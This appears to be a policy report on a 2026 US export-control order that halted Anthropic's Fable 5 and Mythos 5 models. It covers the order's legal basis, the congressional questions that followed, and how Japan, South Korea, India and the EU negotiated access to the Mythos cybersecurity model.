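Controlling the weights would be the easiest to justify, since they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly, and those employees might include the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. Over time, it could also make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad.

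The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build or operate a controlled tool for cyberattacks, the answer could be controlled technology. Anthropic would plainly have released that answer to the user, even though the weights stayed on its servers.

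The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He named the models rather than any kind of answer, and he identified no controlled items that the answers would help someone build. He also restricted answers the model had not yet given, which looks like the potential access that BIS had said was not a release. Most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein explains that to justify blocking all of it, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

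The department could also argue that heavy use of a model amounts to obtaining it. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, copy its models' abilities this way.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Skilled engineers can sometimes use object code to reconstruct the source code, slowly and imperfectly, but the regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distilling a model should count as releasing the model when the possibility of reconstructing source code does not count as releasing the source code.

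This comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion concerns deemed exports. But a user abroad does not receive even the object code, so the department would still have to identify what had left the country. The distillation argument is also too broad, because it applies to every commercial model, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the department did not restrict. It also has little to do with a bypass that revealed software flaws.

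Sanctions law was one alternative. It reaches remote access more easily than export law does, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. BIS could also have published a control in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Mayer Brown suggests this as a later step, so that all developers would know which abilities worry the government.

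The government's case is therefore fairly good on the danger and much weaker on the law. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws would be valuable to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and Anthropic had been telling the public for two months how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Michael cites past limits on encryption exports as a precedent, but those limits applied to software that people could carry or send abroad, while Anthropic's users received only the model's answers.

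### Why Anthropic

Several other models could reportedly find the same flaws, but the government was said to have no plans to impose similar controls on them. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply chain label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the new order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. These circumstances made it easy to suspect a political motive. Just Security argued that the department could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

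The order may also have an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model on general sale and officials had just learned of a bypass. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, told his followers on the night of the order that he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Either way, he found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models.

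On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of frontier models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Two days later, the government blocked Anthropic's models without a published standard or an independent assessment. Anthropic still believed the government should have this power but objected to how officials had used it.

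### What allied countries lost

All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, American and foreign, lost access on June 12, including foreign governments and companies. Lutnick named only those two models, not Mythos Preview, the April model, and Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue. Defense One (2026) also distinguished Mythos Preview from the newer models, reporting that CISA was receiving it just as they went offline.

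In principle, Glasswing members abroad could therefore keep searching for flaws with the older model. They lost access to its more capable successor, if they had received it in its first three days. Anthropic has not publicly named the foreign organisations that had Mythos 5, so the full list of those affected is unknown.

The European Union is the clearest named case of an ally losing access. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and it lost that access days later, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House. Chatham House does not specify which version was offered. If it was Mythos Preview, the order did not require Anthropic to withdraw the offer. The order also unsettled access talks with other allies, and leaders at the G7 summit in June tried to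 renegotiate a scheme for trusted partners.

In Britain, Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting. His more serious concern was what might happen to a service that hospitals depended on. Few can have depended on Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days.

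Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported other reactions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation without diversifying. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted joint work on AI with India. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, accused the United States of holding a "kill-switch" over essential technologies, and Bart Groothuis, another member, warned of "digital colonization" unless Europe built its own models. The European Commission warned that controls "should not be discriminatory".

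Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if the response was misguided or disproportionate. He rejects the reading, suggested by the word "kill-switch", that Washington meant to cut off its allies. The events of June 12 support him, since Americans lost the models too and the reported cause had nothing to do with Europe. The partial return two weeks later is harder to defend from an ally's point of view, because officials could by then choose who got Mythos 5 back and they started with American organisations.

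Alex Stamos, a security executive at the American firm Corridor, said that businesses were reacting to the order by rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from non-American suppliers.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18 two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had still given no official explanation for the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, who had carried out the tests, and whether other public models had the same abilities. They also asked whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, how long the company was given to respond, and what it must do to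 have the controls lifted.

They asked for answers by June 26, the day Lutnick partly reversed the order. His second letter addressed the last question only in general terms.

The fullest public explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House budget hearing. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Jayapal then asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, and he said that this was the job of another part of the department, naming CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

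If CAISI supplied the assessment, its view of Fable 5's safeguards on June 12 matters a great deal. Anthropic says the institute's researchers later judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, so CAISI may have changed its mind after more tests, or officials may have acted before it had finished any. The department has not published an assessment that would settle this.

Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in decisions on licence applications, but he said that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. This explanation is reasonable for the military intelligence provision, but it does not answer the House members' question about section 4817, which they read as requiring consultation before the government controls an emerging technology.

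Members of both parties raised concerns. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

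### Has the power been used, tested or written into law since?

No second order of this kind against an AI developer had become public by early December, but others may exist because is-informed letters are confidential. The June letter became known only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy.

Officials have since suggested that the government could use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the June 2 order. In October Michael agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to Stan. These statements go further than the reason the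 department gave for the letter in June, which was a danger from foreign military intelligence.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model was protected informational material. Legion dropped the case in July after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether answering a prompt is an export. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

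BIS published a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop such companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

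The licence applies to the transfer of the chips, so BIS did not have to argue that using them over the internet is itself an export. The rule also deleted the entry for model weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created that entry, the only one made specifically for models, in January 2025, and the Trump administration had never enforced it. BIS wrote this detailed rule on remote access five months after the Anthropic letter, without adopting the letter's theory about models.

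The department can still send another letter at any time. A developer that received one could ask a court to suspend it, but would have to obey until the court acted or risk criminal penalties. Anthropic obeyed within hours and got its models back by negotiating.

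## How Japan, South Korea and India sought access

Ten days before the June 12 order, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to organisations in Japan, South Korea and India. All three governments had spent the spring asking for access to Mythos. At that time, Britain's AISI was the only institution outside the United States that had it, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site. Japan and South Korea each obtained the model about three weeks after a high-level meeting in May. India began asking in April, but officials confirmed only on November 3 that CERT-In, its national computer emergency response team, had Mythos.

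| Question | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated? | Finance minister with the US Treasury Secretary | Science ministry with Anthropic | IT ministry with the US government and Anthropic |
| What did the government ask for? | Mythos for the government, banks and other critical sectors | Membership of Glasswing and advance information about vulnerabilities | Mythos for CERT-In, and reportedly models hosted in India |
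| What leverage did it have? | Close financial links with the United States | Companies that had invested in Anthropic | A large market for Anthropic and an IT industry that serves American companies |
| What did it receive, and when? | Mythos Preview for the government and some financial institutions, June 2 | Mythos for KISA, confirmed June 3 | Mythos for a few organisations, early June; for CERT-In, confirmed November 3 |
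| What limits are known? | Officials named no bank and did not say whether other sectors had access | Officials named no company | CERT-In is starting with slow trials |

### Japan's route through the finance ministries

Satsuki Katayama is Japan's finance minister and its minister for financial services, so she is responsible for the safety of its banks. On May 12 she met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent during his visit to Japan, and he told her that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Mythos within about two weeks. She announced the plan on May 22, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026).

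Less than two weeks before the meeting, the White House still opposed expanding Glasswing. Either its opposition was already weakening, or it did not apply to allies that the administration wanted to include. Anthropic would have found it hard to make Japan such a promise on its own while officials were objecting to its plans.

Anthropic was willing to cooperate, however. On May 15 its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity. Taira said afterwards that Sellitto had called Japan one of Anthropic's most important countries and said he hoped to cooperate fully, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. An agreement between Anthropic and Japan's AI safety institute had been in place since October 2025.

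Katayama confirmed the result late on the evening of June 2, at a time she had coordinated with Anthropic's announcement. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) contains her fullest explanation of why finance went first. Banks cannot work without cross-border transactions, she said, and the volume of instant payments between Japan and the United States is particularly large. Finance is also a licensed industry everywhere, so governments already have reason to discuss its safety with each other. This was a good argument for Bessent, because a successful attack on a large Tokyo bank could quickly become a problem for the US Treasury too.

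She said the matter was extremely difficult for the Americans. She imagined that officials had needed to settle questions about classified information and defence, and to consider access for the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that does not include Japan. Asked about the pace, she said that "about two weeks" often means three or four, and that the Americans had acted with great sincerity.

Japan's government and "some financial institutions" received Mythos Preview. Katayama would not name the institutions or say whether they included the country's three largest banks, saying that each institution had its own contract with Anthropic. The government had paid nothing and was not involved in those contracts.

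Access was in place, but Katayama had heard no date for the first tests. Preparations were under way within what she called Japan's version of Glasswing. She expected outside specialists to do much of the testing, since only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could test everything themselves. A Japanese bank that wants to check its own systems therefore needs the cooperation of the firms that built them. Those firms may need access too, but Katayama did not say whether they had it.

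Japan had also obtained GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and had already started working with it. In Britain's tests, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well on expert hacking challenges, so Japan probably gained less new ability on June 2 than the attention to Mythos suggested. A second supplier was still valuable. The June 12 order did not name Mythos Preview, but a later order could.

The finance route was less useful for other industries. Katayama had given the Americans a list of other sectors that Japan considered necessary for its economic security, but she left the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, to explain the result. The next day, Matsumoto welcomed "the expanded access for like-minded nations". The government counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water, but by June 5 it had not disclosed whether any company outside finance had Mythos, according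 to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Taira was urging the government to work out how to cover the remaining industries.

Japanese officials had reported preparations by then, but no findings from Mythos. The National Cybersecurity Office planned to work with IT firms to fix software. The Financial Services Agency had told banks in May that top managers, not only technical staff, must deal with the threat. It also said banks should be prepared to shut down their own systems if other protections could not stop an attack.

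### South Korea and the missing agreement

South Korea's government dealt mainly with the company. On April 28, members of the National Assembly pressed the science ministry to act. One of them, Lee Haemin, complained that Britain had secured access through its AISI while South Korea, which wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, still had not joined Glasswing. Asia Business Daily's *'Mythos Shock' Requires National Response* reports that vice minister Ryu Je-myung told the members the ministry was inquiring about joining.

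Ryu's ministry met Sellitto and other Anthropic officials on May 11, the day before Katayama met Bessent. It brought the foreign ministry, the National Intelligence Service, the financial regulator, the Korean AI safety institute and KISA, the agency for civilian cyber incidents. According to Digital Today, the ministry asked for broad cooperation, including membership in Glasswing, and proposed that Korean companies and institutions respond to threats jointly with Anthropic. It also asked for information that would help it prepare before vulnerabilities became public. That information would have been useful even if Anthropic had refused access to the model, because an agency that knows a large batch of patches is coming can tell hospitals and power companies to have staff ready.

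The ministry had reason to expect a long wait, because the White House opposed expanding Glasswing and South Korea had no memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, a general cooperation agreement that Japan, Britain and Australia already had. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in New Delhi in February and then pushed for one. The two sides planned to sign after Anthropic appointed a head for its Seoul office, but the company delayed the office's opening, which also delayed the agreement. In May a ministry official expected the office to open in June.

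Kim Myung-joo, who heads the Korean AI safety institute, was pessimistic. He said that even countries with an agreement, such as Japan and Canada, had not been able to join Glasswing, and that South Korea still had to reach an agreement first.

South Korea joined about three weeks later. On June 3 the science ministry confirmed that KISA had secured access to Mythos and was taking part in Glasswing alongside major Korean companies, Lee reported for Reuters. The Financial Times had named them as Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom. Samsung declined to comment and SK did not immediately respond. The Korea Times' *Korea joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model* adds that KISA expected to receive Mythos Preview and related tools such as Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner. Neither the Reuters nor the Korea Times report mentions a signed memorandum,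 so Kim was probably wrong that one had to come first.

The choice of KISA was a change from late April, when Bae had spoken of joining through the AI safety institute, as Britain had done. KISA was the more practical member for a programme meant to get software repaired, because it deals with break-ins at Korean companies, while an AI safety institute mainly studies what a model can do.

South Korea's most obvious leverage was its companies' investment in Anthropic. Samsung and SK hynix had both invested as "strategic infrastructure partners", and The Korea Times reports that Samsung alone had committed several trillion won. This gave the companies direct contact with Anthropic's management. But nobody has shown that the investment led to access, and Samsung, whose software runs on hundreds of millions of phones, would easily have met Anthropic's test of how many people a successful attack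 could harm. The investment explains even less about KISA. A ministry official quoted by Digital Today mentioned South Korea's new general law on AI as another subject for cooperation, and said that global companies were very interested in how the country would apply it.

Before June, the government was using weaker tools. It had simulated attacks with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, and planned to share the vulnerabilities it found. Some Korean companies were also using GPT-5.4-Cyber through OpenAI's programme. When the ministry announced KISA's entry, it spoke of continuing to use various frontier models and strengthening Korean security technology. It had no findings from Mythos to report yet.

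### India's talks with Washington and Anthropic

Indian companies asked for access to Mythos within days of its announcement. By April 17 the payment firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had pressed Anthropic to let them test their own systems with the model, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). On April 23 Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in the heads of banks and cyber agencies. She said at another event that the IT ministry was talking to the US government, Anthropic and companies already testing the model, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

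By early June, India's talks with the US administration had lasted almost two months. According to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which retells a report in the Economic Times, the government had specifically requested access for CERT-In and would speak for critical infrastructure but not for individual private companies. This avoided favouring one firm over another, but it also meant that Indian companies had to make their own case for access.

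India also asked Anthropic to host its models inside the country, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026), which cites the news site Moneycontrol. Accounts of the Japanese and Korean talks do not mention such a request. Indian officials were worried about national security and about which country's courts would have authority over sensitive data. The worry is reasonable, since a bank that wants Mythos to check its software must send its code to the computers that run the model. MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, a brief from an Indian defence research institute, notes that having a foreign system audit India's national payments company would conflict with the country's policy of keeping such data in India.

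Hosting Mythos in India would have been a much larger concession than answering prompts sent from there. Anthropic would have had to place the model's weights in a foreign data centre, where they would be harder to protect from theft. Lawyers disagreed about whether answering a prompt from abroad is an export, but sending the weights abroad clearly would be. *Explained* (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026), an article in the Daily Pioneer, reports that by August Anthropic was serving models from Amazon's data centres in India, but does not mention Mythos among them.

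India had some bargaining power. Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy research centre, counted more than 2,100 offices in India that do technical and administrative work for multinational companies, many of them Glasswing members. Indian IT firms also write software for businesses around the world, which is close to Anthropic's own reason for choosing a member. Industry estimates ranked India as Anthropic's second-largest market by use, although it had only 5.8% of the company's customers in 2025. Even so, Myind reported in June that the large Indian IT firms were missing from the list of Glasswing members.

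### Conflicting reports of Indian access

Officials said on June 3 that fewer than ten Indian organisations in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance had received Mythos, but did not name them. Three days later Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), a PTI news agency report, included government agencies among the recipients, also without naming any. But on July 3 S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the IT ministry, said that India was still talking to the Americans about joining Glasswing.

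*Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) offers a partial explanation by reporting that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models before the US restrictions ended foreign access. It is unclear which models they used. Anyone could use Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12, so an agency outside Glasswing might have had it for three days. If the agencies had Mythos Preview, the June 12 order did not require Anthropic to end their access. Anthropic may also have approved some agencies in early June that had not started work when the order arrived.

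Public reports are inconclusive, but a handful of Indian organisations probably gained access in the June expansion. CERT-In, for which the government had requested access by name, was probably still waiting in mid-July.

The Commerce Department ended its export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, as ANI reported at the time in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. On July 13, Krishnan still called American export restrictions a hurdle. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, wrote that Washington had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 but kept those on Mythos 5, which was no longer legally the case.

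In practice it made little difference to India. Anthropic was still working with the US government on returning Mythos 5 to partners abroad, and Gupta reported that only the original Glasswing members had the model. An informal arrangement can be harder to deal with than a licence requirement, because a company can at least apply for a licence. India had no published procedure to follow and no deadline by which Washington had to answer.

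Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask to be treated as an ally, or at least ask for a transparent framework, rather than settle for access at American discretion. Cromer (2026) argued in Just Security that the American move away from a rules-based system was causing India to hedge against relying on American technology.

### What 60 to 70 percent of Mythos can mean

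India started testing its systems without waiting for the negotiations. In May, before any Indian organisation was known to have access to Mythos, the IT firms Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their software for flaws the model might find. Infosys was looking for ways to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Outlook Business reported that CERT-In was also testing government login systems and Aadhaar, the national identity programme.

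By July CERT-In had set up a "war room", an isolated environment where its staff used AI models other than Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities in code. Krishnan described the work as a dry run for Mythos, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

Krishnan's best-known claim is that these substitutes offered 60 to 70% of what Mythos could do, but news reports of his July 3 speech differ on what the figure means. Gupta quotes him as calling the models "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos", while *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (IANS, 2026) gives it as the share of the testing work that existing models can do. Gupta's version has the advantage of being a direct quotation, but in neither version did Krishnan name the models or say how anyone had measured them.

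If the figure is a share of the work, it is believable but not very informative. Much of a security test is listing the software an organisation runs, searching it for common mistakes and checking the repairs, and a weaker model can help with all of these. The remaining 30 to 40% may include the most important work, such as finding a flaw that experts have overlooked for decades.

Earlier results for Claude Opus models, which anyone could buy, show how heavily a comparison of ability depends on the test. The number of Firefox vulnerabilities comes from MP-IDSA, and the other results come from the British and company tests described earlier.

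| Measure | Weaker model | Mythos Preview | Weaker model's result as a share of Mythos Preview's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in AISI's simulated company network | 16 (Opus 4.6) | 22 | 73% |
| Success rate on expert hacking challenges | 48.6% (Opus 4.7) | 68.6% | 71% |
| Vulnerabilities found in Firefox | 22 (Opus 4.6) | 271 | 8% |
| Working exploits for Firefox | 2 (Opus 4.6) | 181 | 1% |

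The 8% is only a rough comparison because the Firefox vulnerability counts come from separate studies that may not have involved the same effort. Krishnan's figure could accurately summarize some tests and still be wrong by a factor of fifty or more on another. If CERT-In wants to find and repair ordinary flaws, it can do much with a model that is far behind at writing exploits.

The most useful measure for a defender would be the share of Mythos's findings that the substitutes also find. Suppose Mythos would find 100 serious flaws in a government system and the substitutes find 65 of them. CERT-In could fix those 65, which is well worth doing, but an attacker with a Mythos-class model would need only one of the other 35. Those would probably be harder to find, so human reviewers would be likely to miss them too.

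MP-IDSA is more optimistic about cheaper models, concluding from experiments by two security firms, Vidoc and AISLE, that older models can find critical vulnerabilities at rates comparable to Mythos's. This overstates the results, because the firms reproduced findings similar to Mythos's and did so less accurately.

MP-IDSA argues more convincingly that India has often been slow to install patches. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack two months before it began, but the affected Indian systems were running outdated software or had not received the patch. If institutions cannot fix vulnerabilities as fast as the substitutes find them, a better model will mainly add to their backlog. The missing 30 to 40% will matter more once they have fixed the rest.

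### CERT-In's access in November

On November 3, sources in the IT ministry said that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, which carries the PTI report, does not state which version. The sources said the agency would begin by experimenting and would "slowly route anything we want to test", because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". In early December this was still the latest public account of India's position, and CERT-In had not reported any results.

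It is also unknown how CERT-In got access. The agency may have applied through the process that Anthropic opened in October, or the negotiations may finally have succeeded.

The wait made access less valuable. KISA had Mythos Preview in June, when very few organisations did. By November, many ordinary customers could run similar searches for flaws with Fable and Claude Security, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that month. CERT-In can still use Mythos to find flaws, but it has lost most of the head start that made access desirable in the spring.

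### Why the results differed

Going through the finance ministries may have helped Japan's banks get access, but it was not the only route. Katayama had a promise from a member of the US cabinet, with a rough date she could hold him to. South Korea entered Glasswing in the same week after talks led by its science ministry, with no comparable promise on the public record. India's government was also talking directly to Washington.

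A prior agreement with Anthropic is an even weaker explanation. Japan had one and South Korea apparently did not, yet both joined in June. Canada also had one, according to Kim, but had still not joined in May.

Alliances fit the pattern better. The United States has defence treaties with Japan and South Korea but not with India, and Matsumoto's phrase about like-minded nations suggests that he saw the expansion in those terms. But if Indian organisations entered at the same time, India was not barred altogether. An alliance may have mattered more for government agencies than for banks, because agencies handle secrets and might use a hacking model for spying. No American official has confirmed this.

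India's request for local hosting could also have slowed its talks with Anthropic, since Japan and South Korea are not known to have asked for as much. But only one news report, citing unnamed sources, describes the request, and Indian officials did not mention it when they explained the delay in July.

Anthropic has said publicly that it chooses members by how many people an attack could harm. That cannot explain the difference, because Aadhaar, India's national identity system, alone covers more than a billion people.

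Timing may explain the different outcomes as much as diplomacy does. Japan and South Korea had finished their negotiations by June 2 and received Mythos Preview, which the export order did not cover. Whatever CERT-In had not settled was still open when the order came ten days later, and months of uncertainty about foreign access to Mythos 5 followed. India might have had the same result as South Korea if the process had been slightly faster.

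The three cases are also not independent. Anthropic admitted its new members in a single round, so Japan and South Korea may have gained access through one decision made in the United States. Most of what is known about the talks comes from ministers and officials who wanted to show that they had protected their country. Anthropic and the US administration have not explained why they admitted one agency before another.

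Whether India was slower than Japan and South Korea depends on what counts as access. India was as quick as the others if access by any organisation in the country counts. It was five months slower if only access by its national cyber agency, CERT-In, counts, but Japan never named the government body that received Mythos, so it is unclear whether Japan met that standard. One counterexample is enough to show that a finance minister's promise was not necessary, and that a prior agreement probably wasn't either. Finding out what would have got CERT-In the model sooner would require the American side's account of how it chose recipients.

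## How the European Union and NATO sought access

Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, within days of admitting Japan's government and South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, to Project Glasswing. Japan and South Korea confirmed their access on June 2 and 3. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not confirm until September 10 that ENISA was testing the model. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, which ENISA did not receive. NATO uses OpenAI's models under an arrangement that became public in November.

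### Who negotiates for 27 countries

In Japan, one minister could ask Washington for access and announce the result, but the EU divides this work among several bodies. The Commission negotiated with Anthropic, but ENISA was to use the model. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, and CERT-EU protects the networks of the EU's own institutions. The EU treaties leave national security to the 27 member states, each of which has its own cyber agency.

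An agreement for ENISA therefore does not give the French or Latvian cyber agency the right to use the model. Anthropic also did not have to wait for the EU before giving access to organisations in individual member states. The Financial Times listed Germany and France among the countries in the June expansion, so some German and French organisations probably had access to Mythos about three months before ENISA did.

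Consulting member states also takes time, but it may explain little of the delay, because there is no public evidence that they had to approve the terms for using a hacking model. ENISA (2026) wrote a paper on frontier AI in June and published it in July. Before publication, it worked in comments from EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage large cyber crises. It then discussed the text with its management board, on which every member state has a seat, and circulated it under embargo to national liaison officers and incident response teams. Consultation on terms for using a hacking model could take longer, because they are more delicate than the advice in that paper.

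The Commission was asking Anthropic for a favour while also preparing to regulate the company from August. Britain's AISI has no comparable power over the developers whose models it tests.

### From the first talks to Anthropic's offer

The EU sought access to Mythos as soon as Anthropic announced the model in April, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. In early May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told a parliamentary hearing on May 6 that her office had held some discussions with the company but still had not obtained the model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Politico had reported in April that AI Office officials considered the office understaffed and too weak to respond to a major crisis.

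Around May 11 George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission to offer a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. The description fits GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was then giving to a small group of defenders. Osborne added that the company had also started contacting member states.

From mid-May, the EU had a serious alternative to Mythos, since GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview in Britain's tests.

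Some European officials were less worried than the headlines suggested. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operational officer (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*, 2026), told the May hearing that companies were already using less sophisticated models to repair their own software. He expected "a pain situation for a few years" but no doomsday. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, wanted countries to get the basics right. She pointed to NIS2, an EU law that sets security duties for critical sectors. Six of the 27 member states had yet to put it into national law.

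They had a point, but they represented bodies that had failed to get Mythos, so they had an obvious reason to play down its importance. The Commission acted as though access mattered. It sent officials to San Francisco, where they met Anthropic on May 29, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU agency to have the model.

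### Why the offer took three months to become access

ENISA could not start using the model immediately. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was to agree on terms and set up a framework for secure access on the European side. Outsiders had accessed Mythos Preview through a vendor on Glasswing's first day, and a copy held by an EU agency would interest any foreign intelligence service. The EU therefore had good reason to ask who could log in, from where, and which systems the model could reach.

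The other open issue was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used its model, heise reported, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic made this harder to settle on June 9, when it began storing prompts and answers for 30 days. Some organisations are exempt from that rule, but it is not publicly known whether ENISA is one of them.

The US export order of June 12 interrupted the EU's negotiations over access to Mythos. Chatham House probably overstated the loss when it described the EU as losing access days after getting it. An ENISA official said in early June that the agency did not have active access, and the September reports describe its tests as new.

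The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the version Glasswing members were using when Anthropic made its offer. It therefore explains the delay well only if the two sides had already moved on to discussing Mythos 5.

The controls ended on June 30, but for a time only approved American organisations had Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, also describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. The two obstacles overlapped during the summer, so it is hard to say how much each one delayed access.

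| Period in 2026 | Days | Main obstacle | Where the delay lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 to May 30 | 53 | Anthropic had made no offer, and the White House opposed a wider programme in late April | Anthropic and Washington |
| May 30 to June 12 | 13 | Security arrangements and terms of use | Mostly Brussels |
| June 12 to June 30 | 18 | Export controls on Mythos 5 | Washington, if the talks concerned Mythos 5 |
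| June 30 to September 10 | 72 | Scope of use, and the slow return of Mythos 5 to partners abroad | Brussels, Anthropic and Washington, in unknown shares |

Press accounts put the wait at three or five months, depending on where they start counting. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts from the announcement in April, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) from the release of Mythos 5 in June. On either count, Brussels was mainly responsible for only a short part of the delay, but that part was badly timed because the American order arrived before the two sides had agreed on terms. KISA got access in the same fortnight, perhaps because it had settled its terms earlier or had asked for fewer.

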